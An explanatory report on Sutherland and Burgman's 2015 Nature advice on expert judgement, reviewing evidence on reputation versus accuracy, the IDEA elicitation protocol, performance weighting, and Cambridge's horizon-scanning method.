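# "Use experts wisely": Sutherland and Burgman's 2015 advice to governments on expert judgement

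## The 2015 comment and the case against choosing experts by reputation

"Use experts wisely", a two-page comment by the Cambridge zoologist William Sutherland and the Melbourne risk analyst Mark Burgman, appeared in *Nature* in October 2015. It discusses the judgements that governments ask scientists to make when measurements are scarce, such as how far an animal disease has spread or what a new pest will cost. Governments usually ask someone eminent or convene a panel with no fixed procedure. Sutherland and Burgman argued that this produces worse estimates than necessary, and they gave governments eight recommendations for choosing, questioning and training experts.

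Both men worked in conservation science. Sutherland held the Miriam Rothschild Chair in Conservation Biology at Cambridge from 2006 to 2023, according to Academia Europaea's *William James Sutherland*, and one of his fields is horizon scanning, a systematic search for threats and opportunities not yet well recognised. Burgman directed the Centre of Excellence for Biosecurity Risk Analysis at the University of Melbourne and edited the journal *Conservation Biology*. He had also just published a book on expert judgement, *Trusting Judgements*, which its publisher, Cambridge University Press, promoted alongside the comment in *Harnessing the Power of Experts* (2015).

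A comment in *Nature* is an opinion piece. In *Other submitted material*, a 2009 guide for contributors, the journal's editors described such articles as "often provocative" and said they commissioned every one. Sutherland and Burgman's comment is therefore expert opinion, and by their own standard it needs checking against independent evidence.

Expert elicitation is the specialist term for obtaining estimates or probabilities from experts when data are missing or inadequate. Specialists judge the answers in at least two ways. Accuracy is how close a best guess is to the true value, and calibration is how well stated confidence matches results. Suppose a vet estimates that 40 farms are infected and is 80% sure that the number lies between 20 and 90. If the true number is 45, the guess was accurate. Calibration can only be judged over many answers. The vet is well calibrated if about 80%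 of such ranges contain the true number. Someone can be good at one and bad at the other. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, point out that very wide ranges will contain the true value but give an official almost no information.

### The argument and the eight recommendations

Sutherland and Burgman begin their comment by saying that officials "use expert evidence as though it were data". *Experts Only*, the University of Cambridge's press release for the comment, reproduces the passage. In conservation, for example, the International Union for Conservation of Nature keeps the world's list of threatened species, and Hemming and colleagues quote its guidelines as accepting the "opinion of a single expert" on how uncertain an assessment of extinction risk is. The expert's estimate then goes into the assessment much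 as a field count would.

Experts' values and mood affect their estimates, as do the context of the question and whether they stand to gain or lose from the decision, and experts tend not to notice these effects. According to the release, they often vastly overestimate their own objectivity and the reliability of their peers, so asking an expert or his colleagues whether he is biased is not a reliable way to find out. Sutherland and Burgman therefore concluded that officials should treat estimates as rigorously as data, by testing the experts, reducing their biases and checking their answers against independent evidence. They did not propose replacing evidence with judgement, and they wanted experts to supply evidence without telling decision makers what to do.

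The inference holds even if experts are usually right, because occasional errors are enough to make checking necessary. In an interview with the University of Melbourne writer Holland (2015), *When experts get it spectacularly wrong*, Burgman cited the release of cane toads in Australia in the 1930s, the belief in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and the capture of Sumatran rhinos for zoo breeding in the 1980s, which he thought did more harm than good. He picked these cases because they failed, so they don't show how often confident experts fail. They do illustrate a worry that Burgman, Carr and colleagues (2011) had stated more exactly in *Redefining expertise and improving ecological judgment*, that bias combined with social standing can produce judgements that are "both unassailable and wrong".

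The eight recommendations, with the reason for each, run as follows.

1. Use groups, because their estimates consistently beat those of individuals.
2. Choose members carefully, because expertise falls away outside a person's specialism.
3. Don't be starstruck: age, publications, qualifications and years of experience do not explain how well someone estimates or predicts.
4. Avoid homogeneity, because diverse groups tend to judge more accurately.
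5. Don't be bullied: less assertive people, who draw on a wider range of sources, often judge better.
6. Weight opinions, using test questions to find out whose estimates deserve to count for more.
7. Train experts, because training improves their estimates of probabilities and quantities.
8. Give feedback, because people judge better when they soon learn how their earlier judgements turned out.

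Much of the other advice depends on the warning against being starstruck. If reputation did track accuracy, calling the most distinguished professor in the field would be easy and fairly sensible, and there would be less reason to test experts. Burgman had already tested the claim that it doesn't, and he stated it without hedging in the Cambridge release: "Qualifications and experience don't help to tell them apart."

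### Six workshops in Australia and New Zealand

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, drew on six workshops held between February and December 2010. The participants worked in public health, animal and plant biosecurity, risk analysis, frog biology and weed ecology, and 123 of the 124 gave answers. They ranged from near-novices to people with up to 50 years of experience or as many as 270 publications.

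At the start of each workshop, people briefly introduced themselves. Each person then privately rated everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer questions about the meeting's topic. A person's status was the average rating the others gave them. Participants then received five to ten factual questions whose answers the organisers could check, drawn from sources such as unpublished experimental results and regulatory databases. They answered alone, saw the whole group's answers, discussed the differences with a facilitator, and answered alone again.

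Participants' ratings of their own status agreed strongly with their peers' ratings of them. The correlation was 0.85 overall and ranged from 0.68 to 0.94 across the six workshops, even where most participants were strangers who had heard one another speak for about a minute. People with more years of experience tended to get higher peer ratings in every workshop. Publications and degrees were less consistently linked to peer ratings, partly because nearly everyone in some workshops had a postgraduate degree.

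The correlation between a person's peer rating and the size of their error ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it. A negative correlation means that higher-rated people tended to make smaller errors. None of the twelve correlations was statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues concluded that ranks are "a poor guide to actual performance".

That conclusion is fair, but it is easy to overinterpret because the groups were small. In the largest group, which had 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 in size to be statistically significant at the usual level, and in a group of 13 it has to reach about 0.55. The correlation for the 20 risk analysts who met in Sydney was −0.44 after discussion, which narrowly missed the threshold for a group of that size. Five of the six correlations after discussion are negative, although one of the five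 is almost zero.

Pooling the six gives a better estimate of the size of the link. A simple weighted average, calculated for this report from the published correlations, is about −0.18 after discussion (95% interval roughly −0.36 to 0.01, p about 0.07) and −0.19 before it (p about 0.06). It covers 117 people, because only 14 of the 20 weed ecologists were included in the correlations. At −0.18, reputation would account for about 3% of the variation in error between people. The results are compatible with reputation being either no guide to accuracy or a weak one, but they are hard to reconcile with the strong link that the participants assumed.

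The scoring may also have blurred a modest advantage for the better-regarded experts. To let every question count equally, Burgman and colleagues rescaled the answers to each one so that the lowest value became 0 and the highest became 1, with the true value included in the range. If *r* is a person's rescaled guess and *x* the rescaled truth, the error is the absolute value of log₁₀((*r* + 1)/(*x* + 1)), which they averaged over all the questions. Zero is perfect and 0.31 is the worst possible. If the truth is 10, one person says 1,000 and the rest say anything from 5 to 20, then the guess of 20, double the true value, gets an error of about 0.004, while the guess of 1,000 gets 0.30. Everyone but the outlier looks nearly perfect, so the score catches wild guesses but is less able to separate good judges from middling ones.

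Among the 13 frog biologists, the correlation moved from 0.19 before discussion to −0.47 after it, because several of the most experienced improved substantially once they had clarified the questions and heard other views. Some of what looked like weak expertise in the first round was probably due to misreading the questions.

Burgman and colleagues also compared each group's average answers with those of its highest-rated member. The group was about as accurate or better in almost every workshop, though in Sydney the top-rated person, who was also the second most accurate individual there, was slightly more accurate than the group. But they used the group's answers from after the discussion and the individual's from before it, and discussion improved average accuracy in all six workshops. An official choosing between telephoning one expert and holding a facilitated workshop can use the comparison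 as it stands. It is much weaker evidence about reputation, because only the group's answers had the benefit of discussion.

### Larger samples, novices and specialists

Six small groups are too few to settle the matter, but DellaVigna and Pope (2016) studied it with more people. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, they asked 208 academic economists and psychologists to forecast how hard online workers would try at a simple task under 15 different incentives. Forecasters with more citations, higher academic rank or publications on the topic were no more accurate than the others. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, contrary to the faint tendency in the 2010 workshops. The forecasters had expected those with more citations to do better.

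Hemming and colleagues had 76 people forecast conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. Correlations between self-rating and error ranged from −0.01 to −0.17 across five subject areas, and none was significant. Titles and years of experience predicted accuracy no better. When asked who the experts were, peers named 85 men and 37 women. Yet the median woman's 80% ranges contained the true value 81% of the time, compared with 61% for the median man, though the women's ranges were slightly wider. Nobody knew the proportion of men in the field, so the nominations may have reflected it. Even so, an official who relied on the nominations would have passed over some of the best judges in the study.

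Experience does matter in some fields, and Burgman and colleagues give the example of weather forecasting, where forecasters put their names to predictions and see the results within days. The results of much policy advice arrive years later or never, and when they do arrive, they have several causes, which makes the advice hard to assess. The evidence against choosing experts by reputation comes mostly from questions with similarly slow feedback, or from one-off predictions that nobody had practised making, so it should not be applied to surgeons or meteorologists.

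This does not make expertise worthless. According to the University of Cambridge release, Sutherland and Burgman say that highly regarded experts are routinely no better than novices at making judgements. But Burgman's own 2011 paper accepts that experts generally estimate facts within their field better than lay people do. A year later McBride, Fidler and Burgman (2012), in *Evaluating the accuracy and calibration of expert predictions under uncertainty*, gave ecologists the introduction and methods of papers awaiting publication and asked them to predict the results. In the one case study that also included students, the experts' best guesses were more accurate on average, although the best students beat the worst experts. The students were better calibrated. The experts' 80% ranges contained the truth only 49 to 65% of the time, compared with 76% for the students.

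Even that pattern does not always hold. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the experts' 75% ranges, but the lay forecasters, even the most numerate, were less accurate and more overconfident. DellaVigna and Pope's experts beat students and online workers at forecasting the size of each effect but did no better at ranking the incentives by effectiveness, which is often all a policymaker wants to know.

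The closest thing to support for the line about novices comes from Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*. They asked undergraduates and more experienced researchers to predict which findings would hold up when other teams repeated the work. The experienced group scored 0.57 and the beginners 0.58, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But the experienced group's experience was in research methods, not in the subject of each paper, and both groups scored so close to chance that the comparison is a weak test of which is better.

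The evidence for choosing members carefully is therefore mixed. The gap between experts and lay people supports asking ecologists, rather than lay people, about ecology, but the evidence for matching experts to questions within their speciality is weaker. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (2017), forecasters did marginally worse on studies in their own speciality than on others, with an average error score of 0.61 against 0.52, though the uncertainty on the difference just reached zero. They were also more optimistic about work close to their own. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, reports a similar pattern in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasters. Specialists were no better inside their field than outside it, and their knowledge raised their confidence more than their accuracy. Tetlock's better forecasters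 combined information from many sources and changed their minds more readily, which fits Sutherland and Burgman's advice not to be bullied by the most assertive person present.

Knowledge does seem to matter when it is measured directly instead of inferred from a CV. In the forecasting tournament described in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, volunteers who scored higher on tests of political knowledge and numerical reasoning made more accurate forecasts. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023), numeracy scores correlated moderately with accuracy, while the researchers detected no correlation for education, publications or experience. Prior performance on similar questions is probably the best guide to a good judge, though Burgman went too far when he told Holland it was the only one. Among DellaVigna and Pope's forecasters,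 accuracy on one incentive predicted accuracy on the rest, though more weakly for academics than for everyone else.

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reports the strongest figure, an average correlation of 0.70 between forecasters' accuracy in one tournament season and their accuracy in the next. That measure also credits people for answering more questions, so part of the stability may come from the same people answering many questions each season. The correlation between past accuracy and the accuracy of a single forecast was only 0.13. An official can therefore use past accuracy to decide whom to keep asking over a year of questions, but it is a weak guide to whether that person is right on any one of them.

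## How to question a group of experts and combine their answers

If reputation does not identify the best judge in advance, an official has to question several people and combine their answers. Burgman and his colleagues developed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) for this purpose after the Australian government asked for help with biosecurity decisions. As in the 2010 workshops, experts answer privately both before and after discussing one another's answers, and an analyst then averages the second set. The protocol is a form of structured elicitation, which means questioning experts through a fixed, recorded procedure designed to reduce bias. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, explains how to run each step.

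### Choosing the group and wording the question

The organisers begin by recruiting people of different ages, backgrounds and specialisms. This follows Sutherland and Burgman's advice to use diverse groups, but it fits less well with their advice to keep experts within their speciality, because the protocol admits anyone who can understand the question. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) report in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* that one odd answer can distort the average of a group smaller than five, and that each person beyond 12 adds very little. The guide suggests recruiting 10 to 20.

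The next step is to word the question so that every expert understands it the same way. In the University of Cambridge release, Sutherland gave the example "How many diseased animals are there in the area?" One expert might count animals that have recovered, another might leave them out, and a third might add infected animals that nobody has found yet. Their answers would differ even if they agreed completely about the outbreak, and their average would not be an answer to any of the three questions. A better version would be "How many cattle on these 12 farms will be infectious on 1 June, including cases that vets have not yet found?"

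Checking the questions beforehand helps, but it doesn't catch every problem. When Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol on the Great Barrier Reef, the agencies that collect the data reviewed the 14 questions first, but two were still ambiguous enough to make the experts' answers vary widely.

### The four-step question

Each expert gives four numbers in order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the true value. People who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it when they set the limits, which makes the range too narrow. Starting with the extremes makes them think about what could push the number down or up. Under the guide, the confidence figure should be at least 50%, because a lower one would mean that the true value is probably outside the range, which is rarely what experts believe.

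The analyst then converts every range to the same confidence, usually 80%, so that people can compare them. It may seem pointless to let experts choose a confidence level and then change it, but the guide cites a 2010 finding by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues that people are less overconfident when they have to state their own. If *l*, *u* and *b* are the lowest value, highest value and best guess, and *c* is the stated confidence in per cent, the new limits are

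- lowest: *b* − (*b* − *l*) × 80/*c*
- highest: *b* + (*u* − *b*) × 80/*c*

Suppose three vets answer Sutherland's question.

| Vet | Lowest | Highest | Best guess | Confidence | Range at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 | 8 | 60% | 2.7 to 18.7 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 20 | 80% | 10 to 30 |
| C | 6 | 14 | 11 | 50% | 3 to 15.8 |
| Average | | | 13 | | 5.2 to 21.5 |

A's lowest value is 4 below the best guess. Multiplying that distance by 80/60 gives 5.3, so the new limit is 2.7.

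The formula is a convenient approximation. If C's beliefs followed a bell curve, widening a 50% range to 80% would mean multiplying the distances by about 1.9, but the formula uses 1.6. Hemming and colleagues reply that other methods make little difference to the discussion, and that experts can correct a stretched range in the second round. These are good reasons to use the formula as an aid to discussion, but they are weaker support for the final answer, which uses the same formula.

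### Discussion without consensus

Experts first answer alone, which is the protocol's main safeguard against the most senior or assertive person swaying everyone's estimates. The facilitator then shows the group all the answers under code names and asks people at the high and low ends to explain their reasoning.

In the example, B's guess of 20 stands out. B turns out to have counted recovered animals, which the organisers meant to exclude. B now answers 7, 18 and 12, with 80% confidence, to correct this misunderstanding rather than to agree with the majority. The others keep their answers. The average best guess falls to 10.3, with a range of 4.2 to 17.5.

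Hemming and colleagues describe a similar case from the reef, in which a group estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, divers would count per survey tow. All but one person guessed 0.5 or less, but the outlier raised the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

The discussion removed a very large error, but taking the median (the middle answer) would have removed most of it without discussion. The revised average of 0.32 starfish per tow would also have led a manager to conclude wrongly that an outbreak was under way, because the Australian Institute of Marine Science treats 0.22 as the beginning of one.

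The facilitator does not push for agreement. A rival protocol, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), asks the group to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, warn that seeking consensus can make the final range artificially narrow by hiding the remaining disagreement. An official preparing for the worst plausible outbreak needs to know about that disagreement.

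### What averaging can and cannot do

Suppose a survey later finds that 10 animals were diseased. In the first round the three vets were wrong by 2, 10 and 1, and their average of 13 was wrong by 3. The average was better than the typical member but worse than both A and C. The relationship is exact if errors are squared:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance of the guesses from their own average

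Here that is 9 = 35 − 26. The last term cannot be negative, so on this measure the error of a group's average can never exceed the average error of its members. This is true of any group, even one of novices, so beating its average member is not much of an achievement for a group. The better argument for groups is that the official could not have known beforehand that C would be closest.

The equation also shows why it is a problem if the experts are too alike. If everyone makes the same mistake, the guesses are close together and there is little spread to subtract. But disagreement is not valuable in itself. B's misreading produced most of the spread in the first round, and the group did better without it. The second average, 10.3, was closer to the truth than any of the three vets' guesses.

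Averaging the ends of the ranges is harder to defend. If one vet says 5 to 7 and another says 25 to 27, the averaged range is 15 to 17, which neither vet believes and which is as narrow as if they had agreed. Turning each person's answers into a probability distribution and averaging the distributions would keep both possibilities. The guide acknowledges that in large comparisons using data from earlier expert studies, averaging the ends performed poorly against averaging distributions. It keeps the simpler method for now because participants understand it easily and it needs no assumptions about the shape of anyone's beliefs. It also tells organisers to report each expert's range beside the average, and an official should insist on that.

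### The test on the Great Barrier Reef

Hemming and colleagues tested the full protocol on quantities that monitoring programmes would measure within months, such as water temperature, river discharge and coral disease. They invited 305 people, of whom 76 answered the first round and 58 stayed for the second, in eight randomly assigned groups. They scored 13 of the 14 questions, leaving out the one on turtle strandings because the method for reporting them changed during the study.

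They used the same error score as the 2010 workshops, where lower is better. In the first round, the median error was 0.042 for individuals and about 0.032 for groups. In the second, it was 0.035 for individuals and 0.027 for groups, and six of the eight groups beat three-quarters of the individuals. Averaging, the easiest part of the procedure, had therefore reduced the error by about 0.010 before any discussion, and the second round reduced it by roughly another 0.005.

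Calibration also improved. The median share of the groups' 80% ranges that contained the truth rose from 0.69 to 0.77, which is as close to 0.80 as possible with 13 questions. But that rise amounts to one more correct range, ten instead of nine.

People who changed a best guess improved it about 67% of the time. When a group's average changed, it improved only about 52% of the time, little better than chance. The overall gain in group accuracy probably came from a few large corrections like the starfish one. The study had no control group that answered twice without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions again.

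Pooling all 58 people gave an error of 0.029, no better than the groups of five to nine, and only 69% of the pooled ranges contained the true value. Someone with 58 willing experts would probably do better to divide them into several groups and ask each group different questions.

### Should better experts count for more?

In the example, the three vets' answers had equal weight. Sutherland and Burgman recommended performance weighting, which gives more weight to experts who did better on test questions with known answers. The best-known method is the classical model, developed by Roger Cooke, a mathematician based in the Netherlands.

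In Cooke's method, each expert answers a set of test questions as well as the real ones. For each quantity, they usually give a middle value, a low value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The analyst scores each expert on statistical accuracy (how plausible the true answers would be if the expert's stated probabilities were right) and on how narrow the ranges are, then multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight. The analyst then looks for the set of experts whose combined answers score best and gives everyone else a weight of zero.

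Substantial evidence supports weighting experts by their performance on test questions. Hanea and colleagues point to an analysis of 63 professional studies with 322 experts, and conclude that performance weights usually give better calibrated and more informative answers than equal weights. They also argue that test questions are useful even when the weights make no difference, because without them nobody can check whether the group's answers deserve trust.

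Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, set out the case against weighting experts by their answers to test questions. Test questions add to everyone's work, and good ones are hard to write because they need to resemble questions that nobody can yet answer. The weight also often goes to a very small minority of the experts, and in many cases to one person. The official is then relying on a single expert again, chosen by a test instead of by reputation, which defeats the purpose of consulting a group.

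Relying on the best expert instead of averaging the group's answers could make predictions much less accurate. In a study of erosion in dams, 11 experts answered 11 test questions, and Wilson and colleagues scored their predictions on a scale where higher is better. The equally weighted average scored −1.70, compared with −2.78 for the best individual. All 11 experts had given ranges that were too narrow, and combining them produced a wider, more realistic range.

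Wilson and colleagues propose a method that needs no test questions. It treats the experts' answers as data that update a decision maker's initial beliefs, and it can allow for experts who think alike. They tried a basic version on 45 earlier studies and found a 99.9% probability that it was better on average than equal weighting, but only a 66% probability that it was better than Cooke's method. It is therefore unclear whether the new method is more accurate than Cooke's, though it is less work for the experts.

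Performance weighting is probably worthwhile for an agency that asks the same people similar questions every year, because last year's real questions can serve as this year's test questions. Equal weights are safer when the decision is a one-off and there are few good test questions.

### Diversity, assertiveness, training and feedback

There is less evidence for the other recommendations. The arithmetic supports diversity, but Hanea and colleagues list how diverse a group needs to be as an open question. The reef study did not compare mixed groups with uniform ones, so it is stronger evidence for averaging than for diversity.

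Averaging a diverse group's answers can lose the benefit of its diversity. Wilson and colleagues give a simulated example in which ten experts estimate the chance that a flood will make a pump fail. Eight reason similarly and give probabilities between 0.33 and 0.49, while the other two reason differently and give 0.09 and 0.11. The plain average is 0.35, mainly because more experts follow the first line of reasoning. If those eight all rely on the same evidence, they should not count as eight independent opinions.

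The reef study offers only indirect evidence that less self-assured people judge better. Men were more overconfident than women and received more nominations as experts, which might mean that people mistake confidence for expertise. But the participants whom peers nominated as novices were, if anything, more overconfident than those nominated as experts.

Hemming and colleagues also saw little sign that people gave in to the group, since the typical participant changed only three of 13 best guesses. However, the participants exchanged comments by email through a facilitator, so nobody had much opportunity to dominate. The result does not show that experts meeting in person would face as little group pressure.

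Sutherland and Burgman presented training as effective. According to Hanea and colleagues, the advice on training in structured protocols comes from good practice, and no formal study had shown that training and feedback improve the results, apart from some studies of undergraduates. Including a practice question is still sensible because it takes little effort and helps people understand the format.

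The IDEA protocol gives experts feedback by showing them what other people answered. Sutherland and Burgman wanted a different kind of feedback, in which experts learn how their judgements turned out. An agency that follows the protocol but never sends its experts the true figures has not followed that recommendation.

### The cost, and the choice between protocols

According to the guide by Hemming and colleagues, preparation takes two weeks to four months, and questioning one group takes another two to six weeks. The reef study, which used email and electronic forms, took five weeks from the first conference call. A two-day workshop would be faster but more expensive. Hemming and colleagues advise against asking more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work.

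That limit is a problem for complicated risk models. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) discusses models that need a separate probability for every combination of causes. An event with five possible causes, each either present or absent, needs 32 probabilities, which would take about two days of questions for one part of the model. The paper quotes British government guidance that formal elicitation is "costly in time and resource". The guidance recommends getting rough estimates first and using them to decide which quantities deserve the full procedure, which is good advice for most officials.

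There is much less guidance on which procedure to use. Drury and colleagues describe IDEA as widely used, alongside SHELF and the Delphi method. In Delphi, experts give private, usually anonymous judgements over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. Soares and colleagues, a task force of health economists, also consider Cooke's method and a protocol from Britain's Medical Research Council that normally averages individual answers without discussion. They found "little to no empirical evidence" for choosing between the approaches.

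They therefore suggest different protocols for different circumstances. For example, they suggest SHELF where evidence is very limited and experts need to pool what they know, and Delphi or IDEA where a decision needs the support of many experts. They list a lack of interaction as a weakness of IDEA after describing its group discussion, so their comparison is not entirely reliable on that protocol.

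Many organisations use none of these protocols. Soares and colleagues cite a review of 25 company submissions that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises on treatments for the National Health Service, appraised in 2018 and 2019. Some form of expert elicitation was used in 23 of them, but only four appraisals gave specific details of the method. For an agency without a protocol, adopting any recorded procedure is likely to matter more than picking the best one. *Introducing {aggreCAT}* (Wilkinson and Gould, 2026) describes free software that combines experts' answers, so the calculations are not much of an obstacle. Most of the work is in writing clear questions and having the experts answer them.

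## How horizon scanning at Cambridge finds issues and options

If officials ask about the wrong threat, or offer two options when ten exist, even a well-run group of experts will give them good estimates of the wrong things. Two tasks therefore come before any estimate. Horizon scanning finds the issues worth asking about, and solution scanning lists all the available options for a problem before anyone judges them.

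Sutherland took up horizon scanning because he thought conservationists might have foreseen the environmental costs of biofuels if they had been looking. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels, and the European Union followed with similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the environmental costs, which became clear only much later, according to Sutherland and Ockendon (2019) in *Conservation issues on the horizon*. Sutherland has led a scan of conservation issues every year since 2009, on a budget that was £9,000 a year in 2019.

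### The 2014 conservation scan

The scans use a shortened form of the Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s and relies on repeated rounds of private judgement. Parker, Acland and colleagues (2014) explain in *Identifying the Science and Technology Dimensions of Emerging Public Policy Issues* that in the full version the discussion between rounds is also anonymous, and people whose answers lie far from the rest either change them or justify them. The Cambridge version has only two rounds of scoring, both private, and members talk face to face.

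Sutherland, Aveling and colleagues (2014) describe each step of one scan in *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*. The group's 20 members included academics, professional horizon scanners, staff of charities and government agencies, and someone from the technology magazine *Wired*. Each member proposed at least two issues that seemed to be emerging, globally relevant and little known among conservationists. They also asked other people for ideas, and at least 369 contributed. This produced 81 issues, and every member received a description of about 200 words on each one.

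Members then privately scored each issue from 1 to 1,000, giving high scores to issues that were poorly known and likely to have a large effect. The organisers converted each person's scores to ranks, so that generous scorers had no more influence than strict ones, and averaged the ranks. The top 35 issues went forward, along with four that members asked to keep and four that the organisers had accidentally left out of the first round.

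Each of these 43 issues went to two members who had not proposed it, who researched it and assessed how likely it was to become prominent. The group met in Cambridge in September 2013 and discussed the issues in turn. Whoever had proposed an issue could not be among the first three to speak about it. Members then scored the issues again in private, and the 15 with the best average ranks made the final list. The list included the sinking of drained peatlands in Southeast Asia and the risk to financial markets from fossil fuel reserves that companies may never be able to burn.

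### One issue through two rounds

Brown, Dicks and colleagues (2016) used the same approach in *A horizon scan of future threats and opportunities for pollinators and pollination* and published the ranks from both rounds, so a reader can trace a single issue. Their 17 experts began with 60 issues, one of which was "Policy and market factors exacerbate simplification of agricultural landscapes". Its median rank was 15, joint fourth. Ten experts discussed the 28 leading issues in Malta, and the other seven rescored them after reading a detailed account of the discussion. By then the group had renamed the issue "Corporate control of agriculture at the global scale". Its median rank in the second round was 4, the best of any issue.

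The experts had replaced a vague description with a more specific one, so they had not simply changed their minds about the same issue. This fits Sutherland and Ockendon's experience that specific issues tend to succeed and general ones are hard to respond to.

However, 94% of the group had already heard of the winning issue as originally worded, and at least 71% had heard of each of the six high-priority issues. The least familiar of the 60 issues was the use of gene drives (engineered genes that spread through a population) to eradicate invasive pollinators. It tied with one other issue for second from bottom among the 28. Asking for a single score for both novelty and impact probably makes it easier for a familiar but important issue to win.

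In *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators*, Morrison, Alix and colleagues (2026) scored issues separately for novelty and impact. Experts picked the best and worst issues from small sets, a technique called best-worst scaling, and the organisers multiplied the two resulting scores.

| | 2016 scan | 2026 scan |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | All pollinators, worldwide | Wild pollinators, Europe |
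| Period | Next 1 to 30 years | 2025 to 2035 |
| Experts | 17 | 18 |
| Issues in the first round | 60 | 79 |
| Issues discussed | 28 | 36 |
| Dropped at the end as too well known | 1 | 3 |
| Final list | 15 | 10 |

Separate scores did not solve the problem, because the group still had to remove three well-known issues by hand. One was the direct impact of climate change and extreme weather, which had itself been a high priority in 2016. The top issue in 2026 was the European Union's Nature Restoration Regulation, which had been in force for seven months when the experts met, although its effect on pollinators was still uncertain. The two scans differ too much in region and period for the later list to be used to check the earlier one.

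### A scan for public policy

Parker, Sutherland and colleagues applied the approach to government through Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. They wanted to find scientific issues on which governments would need to engage the public early. They thought the British debate about genetically modified crops in the early 2000s might have been less bitter if the government had done this.

The organisers first asked 930 policy professionals for three emerging issues each. Only 79 replied, naming 131 issues, which the organisers reduced to 100 by merging duplicates. They then asked 352 people from the science community which scientific and technical developments would affect those issues. The 25 who replied named 648 developments. After a round of scoring by the scientists, 55 people met for two days in March 2013, shortlisted issues in four subgroups and voted together on a final list of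 30. One was the spread of 3D printing, which raises the question of who is liable when a product made from a downloaded design fails.

Response rates of 8% and 7%, which would make an opinion survey unreliable, do less harm when the aim is to collect ideas, because one reply can supply an issue that everyone else missed. They matter more for the scoring, because the subgroups used the scores to discard issues. The final vote also came straight after an open debate, and Parker and colleagues do not say whether the vote was private.

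### From issues to options

Once an issue has been found, officials still need to know what they could do about it. Hulme (2024) reviewed scans on invasive species in *Trouble on the horizon* and found that their organisers rarely worked out possible responses, so the results were more useful to researchers than to decision makers.

Brown and colleagues went further than most by listing possible responses beside each of their issues. For corporate control of agriculture, their table lists consumer-led certification schemes and voluntary commitments by companies. It omits competition law and limits on land purchases, though a government might well consider both. The table is useful, but a solution scan would have collected every option, including unpopular ones, before judging any of them. Consulting widely and merging duplicates would work for options as well as for issues.

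In *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*, Seymour, Tolley and colleagues (2026) rated how much scientists know about each of their ten issues and how far society agrees about it. Only the harm that utility poles do to wildlife had both well-established science and broad agreement. For the other nine, they concluded that better science would not be enough and that governments would also need to negotiate with the people affected. These ratings help an official decide what kind of response to look for, but the official still needs a list of options.

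### How far the scans follow the 2015 advice

The scans follow Sutherland and Burgman's advice to use groups, and private scoring gives assertive members less influence. As further protection, Seymour and colleagues kept the proposers' names secret and gave each issue two anonymous "cynics" to criticise it. They also hid the first-round rankings during the discussion, whereas Brown and colleagues displayed theirs, which may have drawn people towards the group's first opinion.

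The scans do not follow the advice to test experts and weight their opinions. Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues mention no test questions in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, and every member's ranks count equally. A practical reason is that a test needs questions with known answers, and the answer for an emerging issue may not be known for ten years. But an organiser who kept each member's scores from the early scans could now check who spotted the issues that grew.

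Equal weighting is a particular drawback in a search for things that few people know about. The organisers now use the median rank instead of the mean to reduce bias. If five members rank an issue 3, 4, 5, 6 and 80, the mean is 19.6 and the median is 5, so one hostile member can't get it rejected. The median also prevents one well-informed member from saving an issue that the others fail to appreciate. Members may argue for keeping a low-ranked issue, but they seldom succeed. They saved four issues in the 2014 scan, at most one in the 2025 and 2026 conservation scans together, and none in either pollinator scan.

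Each year the organisers publish a review of issues from the scan ten years earlier. Members learn what became of the issues they chose as a group, but get no feedback on how good their individual scores were.

### How well the scans have done

The fullest check is *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019), which traced the 15 topics from the first global scan through scientific papers and news reports. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects, six had moderate effects and one had little effect. The other three had not emerged. Sutherland and Ockendon's summary that almost all the issues had grown in importance is generous, since only 11 of the 15 had moderate or widespread effects.

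The result is still respectable, but the people who ran the scan also assessed it, and they reviewed only the topics that the group had chosen. If the rejected topics grew just as often, the scoring and discussion added nothing. Anyone with the original long list could check this. Sutherland and colleagues suggested in 2014 that a scan's value might lie in reducing the share of emerging issues that conservationists miss, which a review of only the chosen topics cannot measure.

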